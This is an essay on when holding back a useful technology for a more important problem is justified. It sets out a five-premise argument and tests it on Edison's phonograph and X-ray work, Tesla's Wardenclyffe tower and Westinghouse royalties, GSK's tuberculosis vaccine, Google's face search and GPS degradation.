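# Holding Back a Useful Technology for a More Important Problem: Edison, Tesla and the Case for Prompt Release

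## What withholding is, and the argument for it

People who control a useful technology sometimes keep it from others, or stop developing it, because they think some other problem matters more. Inventors, drug companies, governments and AI developers have all done this. Somebody usually goes without the technology in the meantime, so the question is when the holder has a good enough reason.

Google's face-recognition technology is an example of withholding. At a conference in May 2011, Eric Schmidt, then the company's executive chairman, said, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* reported the remark and his reason, that people could use the technology in very bad ways as well as very good ones. A face search engine lets its user identify a stranger from a photograph. Allyn's *Why Silicon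 Valley hasn't released face search engines* says blind people might benefit, as might anyone who forgets a name at a party. Stalkers benefit too, and some have already used such tools. Google put everyone else's anonymity ahead of the good uses.

### Four ways a technology fails to reach people

Withholding means keeping back a technology that already works and that others could use. Google's face search is an example. Someone who withholds a technology owes an explanation to the people who could be using it today, and they can't say that the work is too hard or too expensive, because it is already done.

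Setting aside means stopping work on an unfinished technology to work on something else. In April 2018 researchers learned that a tuberculosis vaccine owned by the British drug company GSK had roughly halved the number of infected adults who developed the active disease. The vaccine still needed a large final trial, which GSK did not run. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that GSK concentrated on a shingles vaccine, which earned it more than $14 billion in about five years. GSK denies delaying the tuberculosis vaccine. It says that it cannot do everything, and that it now does the early development of such products and leaves the final trials to others.

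The vaccine was not ready for use in clinics in 2018, so GSK was not keeping a working product from anyone. A critic would have to argue that GSK owed the world either more work or a quick handover. A duty to keep working for other people's benefit is hard to establish, but it is easier to defend a duty to let others take over, and GSK's record on the handover is mixed. GSK took nearly two years to agree a licence with a non-profit institute, Gates MRI, which the Gates Foundation (2020) announced in January of that year. But Gates MRI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) dates the start of the final trial to March 2024, so more than four years of the wait came after the handover. The institute expects results in late 2028. It also cites a World Health Organization estimate that a vaccine of about this strength could save 8.5 million lives over 25 years, an average of 340,000 a year. If the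 trial succeeds, each lost year did great harm, but if it fails, the delay did patients almost none.

Staged release means giving a technology to some users first and to the rest later. Until May 2000 the US government deliberately degraded the civilian satellite-navigation (GPS) signal for national security, as its web page *Selective Availability* explains. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, told civilian users to expect up to ten times better accuracy, enough for an ambulance crew to know which side of a highway to drive to. Civilians had a free and usable service all along, but they went without the extra accuracy of the better signal. The moral question is how large that difference in accuracy was, how long it lasted and who got the better signal first.

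Holding back a technology to work on a more important problem differs from suppressing it to block competition. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the drug company Questcor bought the American rights to a medicine, Synacthen, in 2013 to stop it from competing with Questcor's own drug Acthar. Acthar treats a rare seizure disorder in infants, and its price had risen from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, Questcor outbid three other companies with $135 million in guaranteed payments and only vague plans for the medicine. Questcor and its parent company settled for $100 million and agreed to license Synacthen to a competitor. On the FTC's account, the purchase served only to protect a monopoly, so it raises no question of balancing one public good against another.

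Outward behaviour does not distinguish these cases very well. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) defines suppression as the nonuse and non-diffusion of a developed technology by those who control it, and by that definition Google was suppressing face search. The cases differ in the holder's reason. In one of the paper's examples, researchers at the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers believed they had found a way to remove the carcinogens from smoke, but the company never sold the result. It feared that selling a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that all the others were harmful, and a competitor, Philip Morris, had threatened it. Liggett held back its own invention, as Google did, but to protect itself. Any holder can give a public reason and act on a private one, and Consumer Watchdog reported Schmidt's explanation in order to question whether it was true.

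### Three reasons for holding back

The most common reason for withholding a technology is limited time and money. Thomas Edison left the phonograph for the electric light, and Nikola Tesla passed over wireless telegraphy for wireless power. Stopping work on one project frees a laboratory to do more on another, but keeping the first technology from other people adds nothing to that benefit. Lack of time is therefore a fair reason to set a technology aside but usually a poor reason to withhold it.

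An exception arises when both projects need the same scarce input. GSK's two vaccines share an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. At a World Health Organization meeting in 2019, a GSK executive said the company had only enough adjuvant for its other vaccines, and that whoever took over the tuberculosis vaccine would have to pay about $200 million to expand production. Having another manufacturer make the vaccine could have freed GSK's staff, but it would not have freed any adjuvant.

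Sometimes a technology is held back until a safeguard or defence is ready. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta delayed its AI agent Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security", as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns* (2026) reported. The end of GPS degradation is another example. By 2000 the United States had shown that it could deny the signal to a single region, so it no longer needed to degrade it for the whole world. This reason for withholding ends once the safeguard or defence is in place, and a holder who cannot say what is missing probably has some other motive. Clinton's 1996 directive also set a deadline, committing the government to stop degrading GPS by 2006 at the latest, with yearly reviews from 2000.

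Fear of misuse is different from other reasons for withholding because the holder's aim is to keep the technology out of people's hands. Google gave this reason, and AI developers give it for some of the models they have not released. Licensing and publication appeal much less to such a holder, since either might make the technology available to the people he worries about. But others may build it anyway. Two hackers in Poland developed PimEyes, a face search website, and the company Clearview AI sells face search to police forces. Google's restraint did not stop face search from becoming available, though it may have kept it rarer. That could still matter a good deal. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog, whom Allyn interviewed, fears wide deployment above all, because it would end people's ability to go unnoticed in public.

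This kind of restraint also lasts only as long as the holder chooses to maintain it. Facebook shut down its face-recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. In June 2026, WIRED found dormant face-recognition code in the app for the company's smart glasses, according to Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate*. Three months later, Meta said it had shipped nothing to consumers and had made no final decision, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026).

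### The argument in five premises

Anyone who defends holding back a useful technology because of a more important problem has to make an argument like the following. It is an argument for withholding the technology, but it also applies to setting it aside.

1. Another problem, the priority problem, is more important than the benefits of the technology.
2. Holding the technology back helps to solve the priority problem.
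3. That help is worth more than the cost of delay, which is what people lose because the technology reaches them later than it could have.
4. No cheaper course, such as licensing, publishing or staged release, would do as well.
5. The holder has the right to decide and is fit to judge.

If all five are true, the holder may keep the technology back for as long as they stay true.

Premise 1 is the natural one to cite in public, but it probably contributes least to the argument. A problem can be enormous and gain nothing from one inventor withholding a device, so premise 2 needs its own support. Premise 3 concerns increments. The holder has to compare a certain amount of progress on the priority problem with a certain length of delay, and the total importance of either problem has very little bearing on that comparison.

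Public health ethics has a close parallel to this argument. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, propose five conditions for deciding when officials may override values such as liberty or privacy for the sake of health. Effectiveness, the condition that the measure will probably work, corresponds to premise 2. Proportionality, the condition that the benefits outweigh what the measure infringes, corresponds to premise 3. Necessity and least infringement together make up premise 4. They require officials to look for a less troubling alternative and, where there is none, to infringe as little as they can. Public justification, the duty to explain the measure to the people it affects, covers only part of premise 5, because an inventor can keep even the existence of a device secret, and then nobody can object.

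Childress and colleagues also put the burden of proof on whoever favours the more coercive policy. That burden doesn't seem to fall on an inventor who merely keeps an invention secret, because secrecy leaves everyone where they were, whereas compulsory detention takes away a freedom that the patient had. This argument is less convincing for a patent owner, who can go to court to stop other people from making the invention themselves. In a 1908 ruling that Saunders and Levine quote, the US Supreme Court held that an owner may use a patent or leave it unused, "without question of motive". Justice William Douglas, dissenting in a 1945 case, wanted to abandon that rule. Whatever the law should be, a patent owner who leaves an invention unused and enforces the patent is doing more than declining to help, and should expect to give reasons.

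### A device and a cure

Suppose an inventor has a working device that would save 1,000 lives a year, but she holds it back for five years to work on a cure for a different disease. The obvious estimate is 5,000 lives lost to the delay.

That estimate is too high if a rival would build an equally good device in two years. The rival's device is a substitute, meaning a technology from another source that does the same job well enough. The actual delay is how long users wait until the holder releases the technology or a substitute appears, whichever comes first. Here it is two years, and the loss is 2,000 lives. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, likewise argues that withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. Whether a substitute works well enough depends on the task, however. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute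 for finding software flaws but not for getting the repairs installed.

On the other side of the account, the inventor's freed effort brings the cure forward by three months. The cure saves 10,000 lives a year, so a quarter of a year is worth 2,500. In general:

net gain = (lives the cure saves per year × years by which it comes sooner) − (lives the device saves per year × actual delay in years)

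With these numbers the net gain is 2,500 − 2,000 = 500 lives, and premises 1 to 3 all hold, but the margin is thin. If the rival needs more than two and a half years, or the cure is brought forward by less than about ten weeks, withholding loses more lives than it saves. An inventor probably could not forecast either figure that closely. If she also enforces a patent on the technology, the rival cannot sell, the actual delay goes back to five years, and the result is a net loss of 2,500 lives.

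Now suppose she licenses the device to a manufacturer on the first day. Patients get it at once, and she still works on the cure.

| What the inventor does | Lives lost to delay | Lives gained from the earlier cure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the device herself and leaves the cure to others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps it back five years, with no substitute | 5,000 | 2,500 | −2,500 |
| Keeps it back five years, with a rival's device after two | 2,000 | 2,500 | +500 |
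| Licenses it at once | 0 | 2,500 | +2,500 |

Licensing secures both gains and saves 2,000 more lives than withholding, so Premise 4 is false. The argument fails even though the cure is more important and her work on it helps.

The last row assumes that licensing is quick and takes none of her time. GSK's licence took nearly two years. If hers took two, the device would reach patients no sooner than the rival's, and licensing would be no better than keeping quiet. If the negotiations also took time from her work on the cure, licensing would be worse. She could avoid most of that by publishing the plans and giving up the royalties, if some manufacturer is willing to make the device without exclusive rights.

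## Edison: the phonograph set aside and the X-ray work abandoned

According to the Library of Congress' *History of Edison Sound Recordings*, Thomas Edison set aside the phonograph in 1878 to work on the electric light and resumed work on it in 1887. This short account is nearly right, but judging his decision also requires knowing how good the phonograph was when he set it aside and whether anyone else was free to develop it.

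### The tinfoil phonograph

Edison's machinist John Kruesi built the first phonograph between 1 and 6 December 1877. The speaker turned a grooved cylinder wrapped in tinfoil while talking into a tube. The voice vibrated a diaphragm, a thin plate at the end of the tube, and a hard point on the diaphragm pressed a line of dents into the foil. For playback, a finer point followed the dents and vibrated a second diaphragm, reproducing the sound.

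Edison showed the phonograph to the staff of *Scientific American* on 7 December, signed his patent application on the 15th and received US patent 200,521 on 19 February 1878. In the specification, *Improvement in Phonograph or Speaking Machines*, he wrote that the same foil could be replayed often and that casting would produce cheap copies. But according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a project at Rutgers University that edits and publishes his documents, a tinfoil recording deteriorated rapidly after a single playback, and Edison never managed to make lasting copies.

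The recordings were also short. Paul Israel, the project's director, quotes Edison's estimate that a foot-long cylinder would hold about 200 spoken words. At 150 words a minute that is 80 seconds, so an hour's speech would fill about 45 sheets of foil. Newville writes in *Development of the Phonograph at Alexander Graham Bell's Volta Laboratory* that the foil tore easily and the sound was distorted and squeaky. Edison had designed the machine mainly for dictation, but a typist who needed to hear a difficult sentence twice could not work from a recording that was already deteriorating.

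The investors who licensed the phonograph knew that it was unfinished. Under the *Agreement with Gardiner Hubbard, George Bradley, Charles Cheever, Hilborne Roosevelt*, dated 30 January 1878 and now in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, they paid Edison $10,000 to perfect the machine and promised him 20 percent of the selling price of each one. He had a year to produce something satisfactory for dictating letters or reproducing music. If he failed, they could cancel, and he was to return $8,000. They got the exclusive right to make and sell phonographs in the United States, except in clocks, watches and toys, which he had licensed to others. Edison could end the contract if they failed to put up $50,000 within a year or to work at the business with reasonable diligence, so they could not simply leave the invention unused.

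The investors incorporated the company on 24 April, and Edison's royalty was on sales. Later accounts are unreliable on both points. museum-digital's *Edison Speaking Phonograph Co*, for example, quotes one that dates the company to 24 January and gives Edison 20 percent of the profits. His royalty was worth little unless the company sold machines, and at first its managers preferred not to. They expected Edison's improved model soon and thought that old machines in public hands would then hurt their business. They said they would rather "call them in and smash them up".

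So they exhibited the phonograph instead. James Redpath, who had founded a lecture agency, trained eighty exhibitors, who each paid $100 for the right to charge the public 25 cents to hear it. By the end of 1878 Edison had netted a little over $4,000, about a quarter of it from the exhibitions.

### The turn to electric light

In March 1878 Edison wrote to Rufus Lapham that he was busy "night and day" with the phonograph. By autumn he had almost stopped working on it. He had built working prototypes of the improved model, a spring-driven disc machine, but could not turn them into a product. In July he went west for six weeks, and on 27 August, the day after he got home, he began experiments on electric light.

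On 8 September Edison visited the Connecticut workshop of William Wallace, who had developed a system of arc lamps. A reporter who went along, quoted by the Thomas A. Edison Papers, found him "enraptured", running back and forth between the lights and the instruments. Eight days later the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel* carried his announcement, premature by at least a year, that he could make electricity a cheap substitute for gas. He returned to the phonograph for two weeks in October to work on a dictation model, but the Papers' chronology lists no more phonograph experiments until October 1886, eight years later.

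Money must have been part of the attraction. In November 1878 Edison assigned his lighting patents to the new Edison Electric Light Company for stock, royalties and $30,000, three times what the phonograph investors had initially paid him. Newville reports an allegation that Edison agreed to spend the next five years on New York's light and power system. If he did, he was no longer free to divide his time as he liked. The Edison Papers' chronology lists the patent assignment but no such agreement.

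He also seems to have lost faith in the phonograph. Baida's *No Slur Intended* repeats a story from Robert Conot's biography in which Edison tells his assistant Samuel Insull, in the early 1880s, that nobody will ever try to steal the phonograph because it has no commercial value. The story is second-hand, but Uriah Painter, one of the 1878 investors, made a similar claim in a letter to Insull of 28 April 1888. He wrote that he and Edison had both discovered that the machine was only a toy, and that he hoped to sell out before the public noticed. Painter's account of Edison's opinion was out of date by then, since Insull replied that Edison was confident and spending heavily, but it fits how Edison had spent his time in the years before.

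The electric light did take up most of Edison's laboratory for a while, and in 1882 alone he signed at least 87 patent applications on electric lighting, electric railways and batteries. Lack of time is a good explanation for why he left the phonograph alone in 1880, but a poor one by 1885, because he had found room for other projects. He organised an ore-milling company in 1879, put a man in charge of preserving fruit in a vacuum in 1881, and was applying for patents on telegraphs and telephones again by early 1885. He could probably have spared somebody for the phonograph too, since two of his associates had improved the exhibition model while he was out west.

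Edison may have believed that light would do the public more good than recorded sound, but these letters and contracts are about money and prospects and never compare the public benefits of the two. He came closest to such a comparison in October 1879, when he told a woman who had asked about another invention, the megaphone, that he could not say when he would finish it because he was "busily engaged on the electric light". He was explaining the delay, not trying to justify it.

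### What the light gained

Researchers had worked on incandescent lamps for forty years without making one that would last in commercial use, as Israel writes in an essay on the electric light. Edison's advantage was that he designed the lamp and the network together. Suppose a network has to deliver power P at voltage V through wires of resistance r. The current is P/V, and the wires waste part of the power as heat:

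heat lost in the wires = (P/V)² × r

Doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter, or lets the builder keep the same loss with a quarter of the copper, which was a large part of the expense. But a lamp that draws the same power at twice the voltage must have four times the resistance. Edison therefore wanted high-resistance lamps, and his assistant Charles Batchelor dismissed a competing low-resistance design in November 1878, arguing that it would need enormous conductors.

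Edison ran his first successful experiment with a high-resistance carbon filament on 22 October 1879. He demonstrated the lighting system to the public at Menlo Park, his New Jersey laboratory, on 31 December. His power station at Holborn Viaduct in London began operating in January 1882, and he opened the Pearl Street station in New York that September.

It is harder to say how much of this depended on his leaving the phonograph. Other people were close behind or claimed to be ahead. Within two weeks of the lighting company's incorporation, his investors were worrying about a rival claim by William Sawyer and Albon Man. Still, the system was Edison's own idea and needed his attention, so premise 2, that holding the technology back helps to solve the priority problem, is plausible in his case. It is much less plausible for the rest of his staff, because leaving one assistant other than Batchelor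 on the phonograph would have slowed the light very little.

### Wax, and the cost of the gap

Alexander Graham Bell's Volta Laboratory solved the tinfoil problem. Bell's father-in-law, Gardiner Hubbard, was president of Edison's licensee, the Edison Speaking Phonograph Company, which was in financial trouble because people were reluctant to buy a machine that seldom worked well. By one participant's account, Hubbard interested Bell in improving the phonograph in 1879. Bell used $10,000 of prize money to set up the laboratory in Washington with his cousin Chichester Bell and an instrument maker, Charles Sumner Tainter.

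By 1881 they had filled the grooves of an Edison cylinder with wax and recorded on the wax. They later cut the record with a sharp stylus, which removed wax, whereas Edison's point had only dented foil. They played it back with a dull, loosely mounted stylus that was gentler on the groove. Wax gave much better sound and survived many replays, so a typist could go back over a passage, and a customer might reasonably pay for a piece of music. They called their machine the graphophone.

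The associates sealed the 1881 machine in a box at the Smithsonian Institution instead of patenting it. Opening the box required the consent of two of the three men. The machine was hardly ready for office use. It played recordings with a jet of compressed air, and Tainter noted with some satisfaction that he could understand the words from eight feet away. The associates applied for patents in 1885, once they were sure their inventions were practical, and obtained the main ones on 4 May 1886.

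Edison resumed work on the phonograph five months later. The Bell patents were surely one reason. When his agent George Gouraud wrote to him about the graphophone in 1887, Edison replied on 21 July that he would under no circumstances have anything to do with Bell and "his phonograph pronounced backward". He organised a new phonograph company that October. In May 1888 he began saying that his perfected machine would be ready in "a few weeks", and small-scale production of the new machine, which used wax, started in about October.

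Edison's eight years away from the phonograph delayed a practical machine by about five years at most, and perhaps not at all. He had tried wax in 1877 but found foil easier, and he kept favouring foil in later experiments, so he might have gone on failing had he stayed. At the Volta Laboratory's pace, about six years from the start to the patent applications, he would have had a practical machine in late 1884, perhaps a year before the laboratory did. At his own pace from October 1886, about two years, he would have had one in late 1880, five years before the laboratory. The five-year estimate is generous, because by 1886 he could read the Bell patents, an advantage he would not have had earlier.

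The delay therefore deprived people of somewhere between nothing and five years' use of an early dictating machine, and offices had shorthand writers in the meantime. Newville says that even after wax was introduced, it took several more years, and further work by Edison and others, before the talking machine became a major factor in home entertainment. Some of what listeners lost was permanent, since a singer who died in 1883, for example, can never be recorded. But if Edison's move brought public electricity supply forward by even a year or two, the delay was probably worthwhile.

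### Whether Edison withheld anything

Edison set the phonograph aside but did not withhold it. He had published the design in his patent, demonstrated the machine to members of Congress and President Hayes, and licensed it in the United States and Britain. The investors were paying him to finish it, which they would not have done if it had already worked well enough.

Edison's licensees came closer to withholding the phonograph than he did. People were asking to buy the existing machine, poor as it was, but the licensees kept it off the market to protect sales of a better one, which then failed to arrive. They did sell a small parlour model for a while. The Volta associates kept the best evidence that wax could replace foil in a sealed box for four years, and anyone else working on recorded sound would have wanted that evidence more than another tinfoil machine. Neither group held back its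 work to pursue a more important problem.

A better complaint against Edison is that he left his licensees stranded. They had paid for an improved machine, and because their licence was exclusive, he could not invite another American manufacturer to try. If Hubbard had guarded that licence closely, the public might have waited until Edison chose to return to the phonograph. Instead, Hubbard asked his son-in-law for help. The patent was also weaker than it looked, because it did not mention recording by removing material, as cutting wax does. That omission later became the basis of an important lawsuit. Hubbard's good sense and the gap in the patent helped shorten the wait, and Edison deserves no credit for either. Granting an open licence, or appointing a successor for the work in his own laboratory, would have been more reliable and would have taken almost nothing away from the work on the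 electric light.

### The fluoroscope

With X-rays Edison did the opposite. He showed a device to the public within months, then gave up the work years later out of fear. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in November 1895. By May 1896 Edison was showing a fluoroscope at an electrical exhibition in New York, where hundreds of people lined up to see their own bones, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Clarence Dally*. The fluoroscope was a tapering box with an eyepiece at one end and a fluorescent screen at the other. When a person put a hand between the screen and an X-ray tube, the rays that got through made the screen glow, and the bones showed up as shadows. A surgeon could see inside a living body without waiting for a photograph.

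X-rays helped surgeons locate foreign objects, and Edison said that they made operations for appendicitis almost sure. When an assassin shot President McKinley in Buffalo in September 1901, Edison's assistant Clarence Dally went there to set up an X-ray machine in case the surgeons needed to find the bullet. The doctors did not X-ray McKinley because they thought he was too unstable, and he died a week after the shooting.

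Dally was badly injured by then. He was a glassblower who made X-ray tubes at Edison's laboratory and tested them day after day by holding his hand in front of them. Accounts differ on the dates of his illness. The Smithsonian article dates his first lesions to 1900 and the loss of his left arm to 1902. In the New York World's *Edison Fears Hidden Perils of the X-Rays* (1903), his surgeon, W. B. Graves, said that Dally first came to him nearly seven years earlier and lost the arm two years before the interview. In both accounts, surgeons later removed four fingers from his right hand. Dally died of cancer in 1904, aged 39.

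Graves had treated Dally, so his dates probably deserve more weight, and they reflect worse on Edison. Edison told the same newspaper that he had stopped experimenting two years earlier, when he nearly lost his own sight. If both men remembered correctly, the work continued for four or five years after Dally first needed a surgeon. Edison said that he had warned Dally, but that Dally persisted out of enthusiasm and insisted on the most powerful tubes. That may be true, but Dally was his employee, working in his laboratory, and Edison could have forbidden the tests. He did keep Dally on the payroll after Dally could no longer work.

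Dally was hurt mainly by making and testing X-ray tubes, which he would have done even if Edison had shown the fluoroscope to nobody, so its early release was not the main cause of his death. Public demonstrations added to the damage. At one exhibition he put his head in the beam so that visitors could see through it, and his hair and moustache fell out. Visitors who looked once were exposed only briefly. Early release most endangered operators elsewhere, who would use the rays every day and knew no more about them than Dally did.

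Withholding the fluoroscope for a few years would have protected those operators only if somebody had used the time to find out what the rays did to skin. According to Graves's dates, Edison's laboratory had evidence of that within about a year of Röntgen's discovery. Publishing a prompt warning and forbidding staff to test tubes on their own bodies would have protected more people than secrecy, without depriving any patient of an X-ray. Premise 4 concerns alternatives like this, which sacrifice less than withholding the technology. Doctors were eventually warned by Dally's injuries, which Graves thought had done more than anything else to teach them what to avoid.

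Edison did keep one product from the public, the fluorescent lamp that had been the aim of his X-ray research. He said that he could make one, but that it would kill everybody who used it continuously. Withholding it required no weighing of priorities, because nobody is worse off without a lethal lamp. He told the reporter that he was afraid of X-rays, but he still called them valuable to surgery in experienced hands. His withdrawal from the research made his own laboratory safer, and patients probably lost very little because doctors went on using X-rays without him.

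## Tesla: wireless messages passed over for wireless power

In 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan paid Nikola Tesla to build a station that would send wireless messages across the Atlantic. Tesla tried to make it send electric power around the world as well, and it ended up doing neither. Using the story as a warning against neglecting a useful invention for a grander one is fair to Tesla only if he could have built the wireless telegraph, which is doubtful.

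### Wardenclyffe

Tesla had been demonstrating electricity without wires for ten years by then. His biographer W. Bernard Carlson, in *Places of Invention*, describes a May 1891 lecture in which Tesla stood between two large zinc sheets connected to a high-voltage coil. He held a long gas-filled tube in each hand, and both tubes glowed although no wire touched them. In 1898 he patented a wireless-controlled boat. The next year, at Colorado Springs, he sent enough current through the ground to light bulbs a mile away.

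Tesla cared more about power than about messages. By 1893, according to a Technology and Society review of Carlson's biography, he hoped to start a second electrical revolution by sending power and messages through the earth. But messages were easier to sell, and in late 1900 he told Morgan that he could outdo the transatlantic cable. He asked for $100,000 to build a plant in less than a year, according to Tesla Universe's *Wardenclyffe*, and Morgan agreed to provide $150,000. Under their contract of March 1901, Morgan got 51 percent of the company and of the resulting patents.

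In June Tesla read an article by Guglielmo Marconi, whose radio telegraph was already reaching beyond the horizon, and concluded that Marconi was copying him. He decided that a small station would no longer impress investors. In July he asked Morgan for a much larger plant and more money. Morgan refused, but Tesla went ahead at Wardenclyffe, on Long Island. His architect priced a 600-foot tower at $450,000, three times Morgan's whole investment, so Tesla settled for 187 feet.

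It is unclear how much Morgan knew about the plan to transmit power. PBS reports that Tesla intended a large demonstration of power transmission from the start, despite what he told Morgan, but Carlson writes that Morgan invested in a wireless power scheme. On 3 July 1903 Tesla wrote to Morgan that if he had explained all this earlier, "you would have fired me out of your office", which suggests that he had not told him. But a month before the contract, Tesla had predicted in a popular magazine that he would send industrial power any distance without wires. Morgan may have known of this ambition without agreeing to pay for it.

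On 12 December 1901, Marconi received the letter S in Newfoundland from a transmitter in Cornwall. Carlson describes Tesla as putting the final touches on his tower at the time, but that is probably a year too early. According to Tesla Universe, builders only began the foundations in the second half of 1901, and the dome was still unfinished in early 1903.

By then Tesla was running out of money. He complained to Morgan that prices had doubled or tripled, and on 14 July 1903 Morgan replied that he was not inclined to advance any more money. That night and for several nights afterwards, people nearby saw flashes like lightning coming from the tower. Neither Tesla nor his workers would explain them, and the plant seems never to have run again. Tesla and his staff left in about 1906. In 1915 he handed the deed to the Waldorf-Astoria hotel, where he owed about $20,000 in bills. A salvage company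 demolished the tower over the summer of 1917, and the scrap sold for $1,750 more than the demolition cost.

### Whether he had a telegraph to pass over

Tesla sometimes talked as if he had a working wireless telegraph. When reporters asked about Wardenclyffe, he said he had been sending wireless messages over long distances "for some time", but could not say whether he would go into the business. If that was true, he was withholding a working telegraph when most ships at sea had no way to call for help.

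Tesla had favoured a grand idea over a practical one before. *Learning from a Wizard* (Carlson, 2005) describes how his backer Alfred Brown objected in 1887 that Tesla's new electric motor needed four wires from the generator, when existing systems of that kind used two. Within days Tesla designed several motors that could run on two wires. He then hid the designs from his patent attorney for six months, because he feared the attorney would patent them and neglect the beautiful general principle. This is the nearest Tesla is known to have come to withholding a useful invention for the sake of a more important one. He gained nothing by the delay, which weakened his patents and led to years of litigation.

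Thomas White (2012), in *Nikola Tesla*, argues that Tesla had no long-distance telegraph to pass over. Marconi's system used radio waves, which travel through space from an antenna. The physicist Heinrich Hertz had demonstrated these waves in the 1880s, but Tesla thought Hertz had misinterpreted his own experiments. As late as 1919, Tesla insisted that such waves were of little use beyond the line of sight. He planned instead to drive alternating current into the ground and let distant receivers draw it out, but he admitted in 1919 that his early proposals had not specified a receiver. White perhaps understates what Tesla could do, since the boat must have carried a receiver of some sort, though steering a boat from nearby is much easier than sending a message to England.

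Tesla's method was even less promising for power. Suppose a station drives a current I into flat, uniform ground at a single point. The current spreads out in all directions below the surface, so at a distance r the amount flowing through each unit of area is:

current density = I / (2πr²)

The power received from a wireless transmitter at a thousand miles is a millionth of what it is at one mile. That might be enough for a telegraph, because a sensitive receiver can detect a faint signal, but running a motor takes far more energy. When engineers objected, Tesla replied that the energy would not dissipate, because the system would expend it only where somebody collected it. He expected the whole earth to resonate, as a glass does when a singer finds the right note. Lighting bulbs a mile away could not confirm that the whole earth would resonate. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with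 W. Bernard Carlson* (2014), Carlson said that Tesla observed real phenomena in Colorado but interpreted them in unusual ways.

Tesla's mistaken theory need not have prevented him from building a telegraph. Marconi's critics expected his waves to travel in straight lines and miss any receiver beyond the horizon, and experts took years to agree on why they did not. Marconi kept increasing the distance to see what happened, while Tesla went from a mile to the whole planet without trying the distances in between. Some of the most prominent transoceanic radio stations later used frequencies close to Tesla's, so a powerful transmitter of his might have sent usable radio signals even if his theory of them was wrong. The radio engineer Edwin Armstrong, whom White quotes, wrote in 1943 that further experiments might well have led Tesla to Marconi's discoveries.

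So the sceptics are right that Tesla withheld nothing, and his remark to the reporters was probably a boast. But he had a contract for a modest message station, the promise of enough money to attempt one and some chance of making it work, and he gave that up for a much larger project.

The public probably lost little by Tesla's choice. On his own schedule he would have had a station by early 1902, a few months after Marconi's signal. That signal was a single letter of Morse code, and Marconi did not open a regular public service across the Atlantic until 1907, so in principle the delay could have been as long as five years. For that, Tesla, who had less experience of signalling and a worse theory, would have had to do in one year what took Marconi's company another six. Undersea cables carried messages between the continents in the meantime, though they could not serve ships.

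Tesla's decision was bad even by the standard of his own priority. Premise 2 requires that holding back the lesser technology helps to solve the priority problem, but a telegraph that earned money could have paid for experiments with power. Tesla came to see this himself, and said after Morgan's refusal that it was "absolutely imperative for me to put out something commercial without delay". Premise 4 concerns whether there was a cheaper course. Building the small station first would have been one, and Morgan had already offered to pay for it. Premise 5 is doubtful too, since Morgan had bought a controlling share of a message company and Tesla changed its purpose over his objection.

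### The Westinghouse royalties

Tesla had handled his electric motor much better ten years earlier, when he gave up royalties to help get it into use. The motor ran on alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers can raise the voltage of this current to reduce the power lost in the wires, then lower it for the customer. The motor used two or more alternating currents that were out of step with one another. Together they produced a rotating magnetic field, which turned the moving part without the sparking contacts of earlier motors.

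The manufacturer George Westinghouse bought the patents in July 1888. According to Carlson, who cites the agreement, Westinghouse paid $25,000 in cash and $50,000 in notes, plus a royalty of $2.50 per horsepower on each motor. Seifer (1996), in *Wizard*, gives the royalty as $2.50 per watt, which would be about 750 times as much and must be a slip. The contract also guaranteed a minimum royalty each year, even if Westinghouse sold no motors.

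Westinghouse sold very few of Tesla's motors. The motor needed a lower frequency than his power stations supplied, and in 1890 his company stopped work on it. He was also short of money, and his backers objected to the royalties owed to Tesla. In early 1891 he warned Tesla that if he lost control of the company, Tesla would have to deal with the bankers. Tesla released him from the royalty clause. Seifer writes that "no one knows for sure exactly what happened", but he thinks that Westinghouse tacitly promised to resume work on the motor in return. The company resumed work in 1891, and its machines were running a Colorado mine that year and a power station at Niagara Falls by 1895.

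The popular version, as told in Cheney's *Tesla* (1981), is more dramatic: Westinghouse tells Tesla that his decision will determine the fate of the company, and Tesla offers to tear both copies of the contract to pieces. Smithsonian magazine's *Nikola Tesla and the Tower That Became His ‘Million Dollar Folly’* repeats the story. The source notes in The Parrot and the Igloo's *The Electrician* trace the scene to John O'Neill's 1944 biography and add that Tesla had screened such scenes himself. The release is well attested, but the speeches and the torn paper may rest only on Tesla's memory, decades later.

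O'Neill also calculated that Tesla gave up $12 million, and Cheney reports a rumour that royalties of about that size had already built up within four years of the contract. The rumour cannot be right, because at $2.50 per horsepower, $12 million would require 4.8 million horsepower of motors. The Tesla motor at the Colorado mine had 100 horsepower, so the royalty on it would have been $250. Tesla was not owed a fortune in 1891, though he may have given up one in future royalties.

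Tesla still received some money for the patents. Westinghouse's annual report for 1897 gave a figure of about $216,000 for them. Cheney treats this as an outright purchase that replaced the royalties. Seifer thinks it was roughly the total the company had paid since 1888, about half of which went to Tesla and the rest to his partners. The guaranteed minimums were $5,000 in the first year, $10,000 in the second and $15,000 a year after that. With the original $75,000, they would have come to between $195,000 and $210,000 by 1897, which fits Seifer's interpretation. But the minimums still due in early 1891 added up to between $210,000 and $225,000, which fits Cheney's equally well.

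A purchase would also have made sense at the time, because Westinghouse had just settled more than 300 patent suits with its main competitor, according to a June 1896 notice in Tesla Universe's *General Electric*. Carlson's biography, as cited in The Parrot and the Igloo, puts the guaranteed payments at $315,000 over the 17-year life of the patents. Whichever interpretation is correct, Tesla and his partners received a good part of that sum and lost the chance to receive much more.

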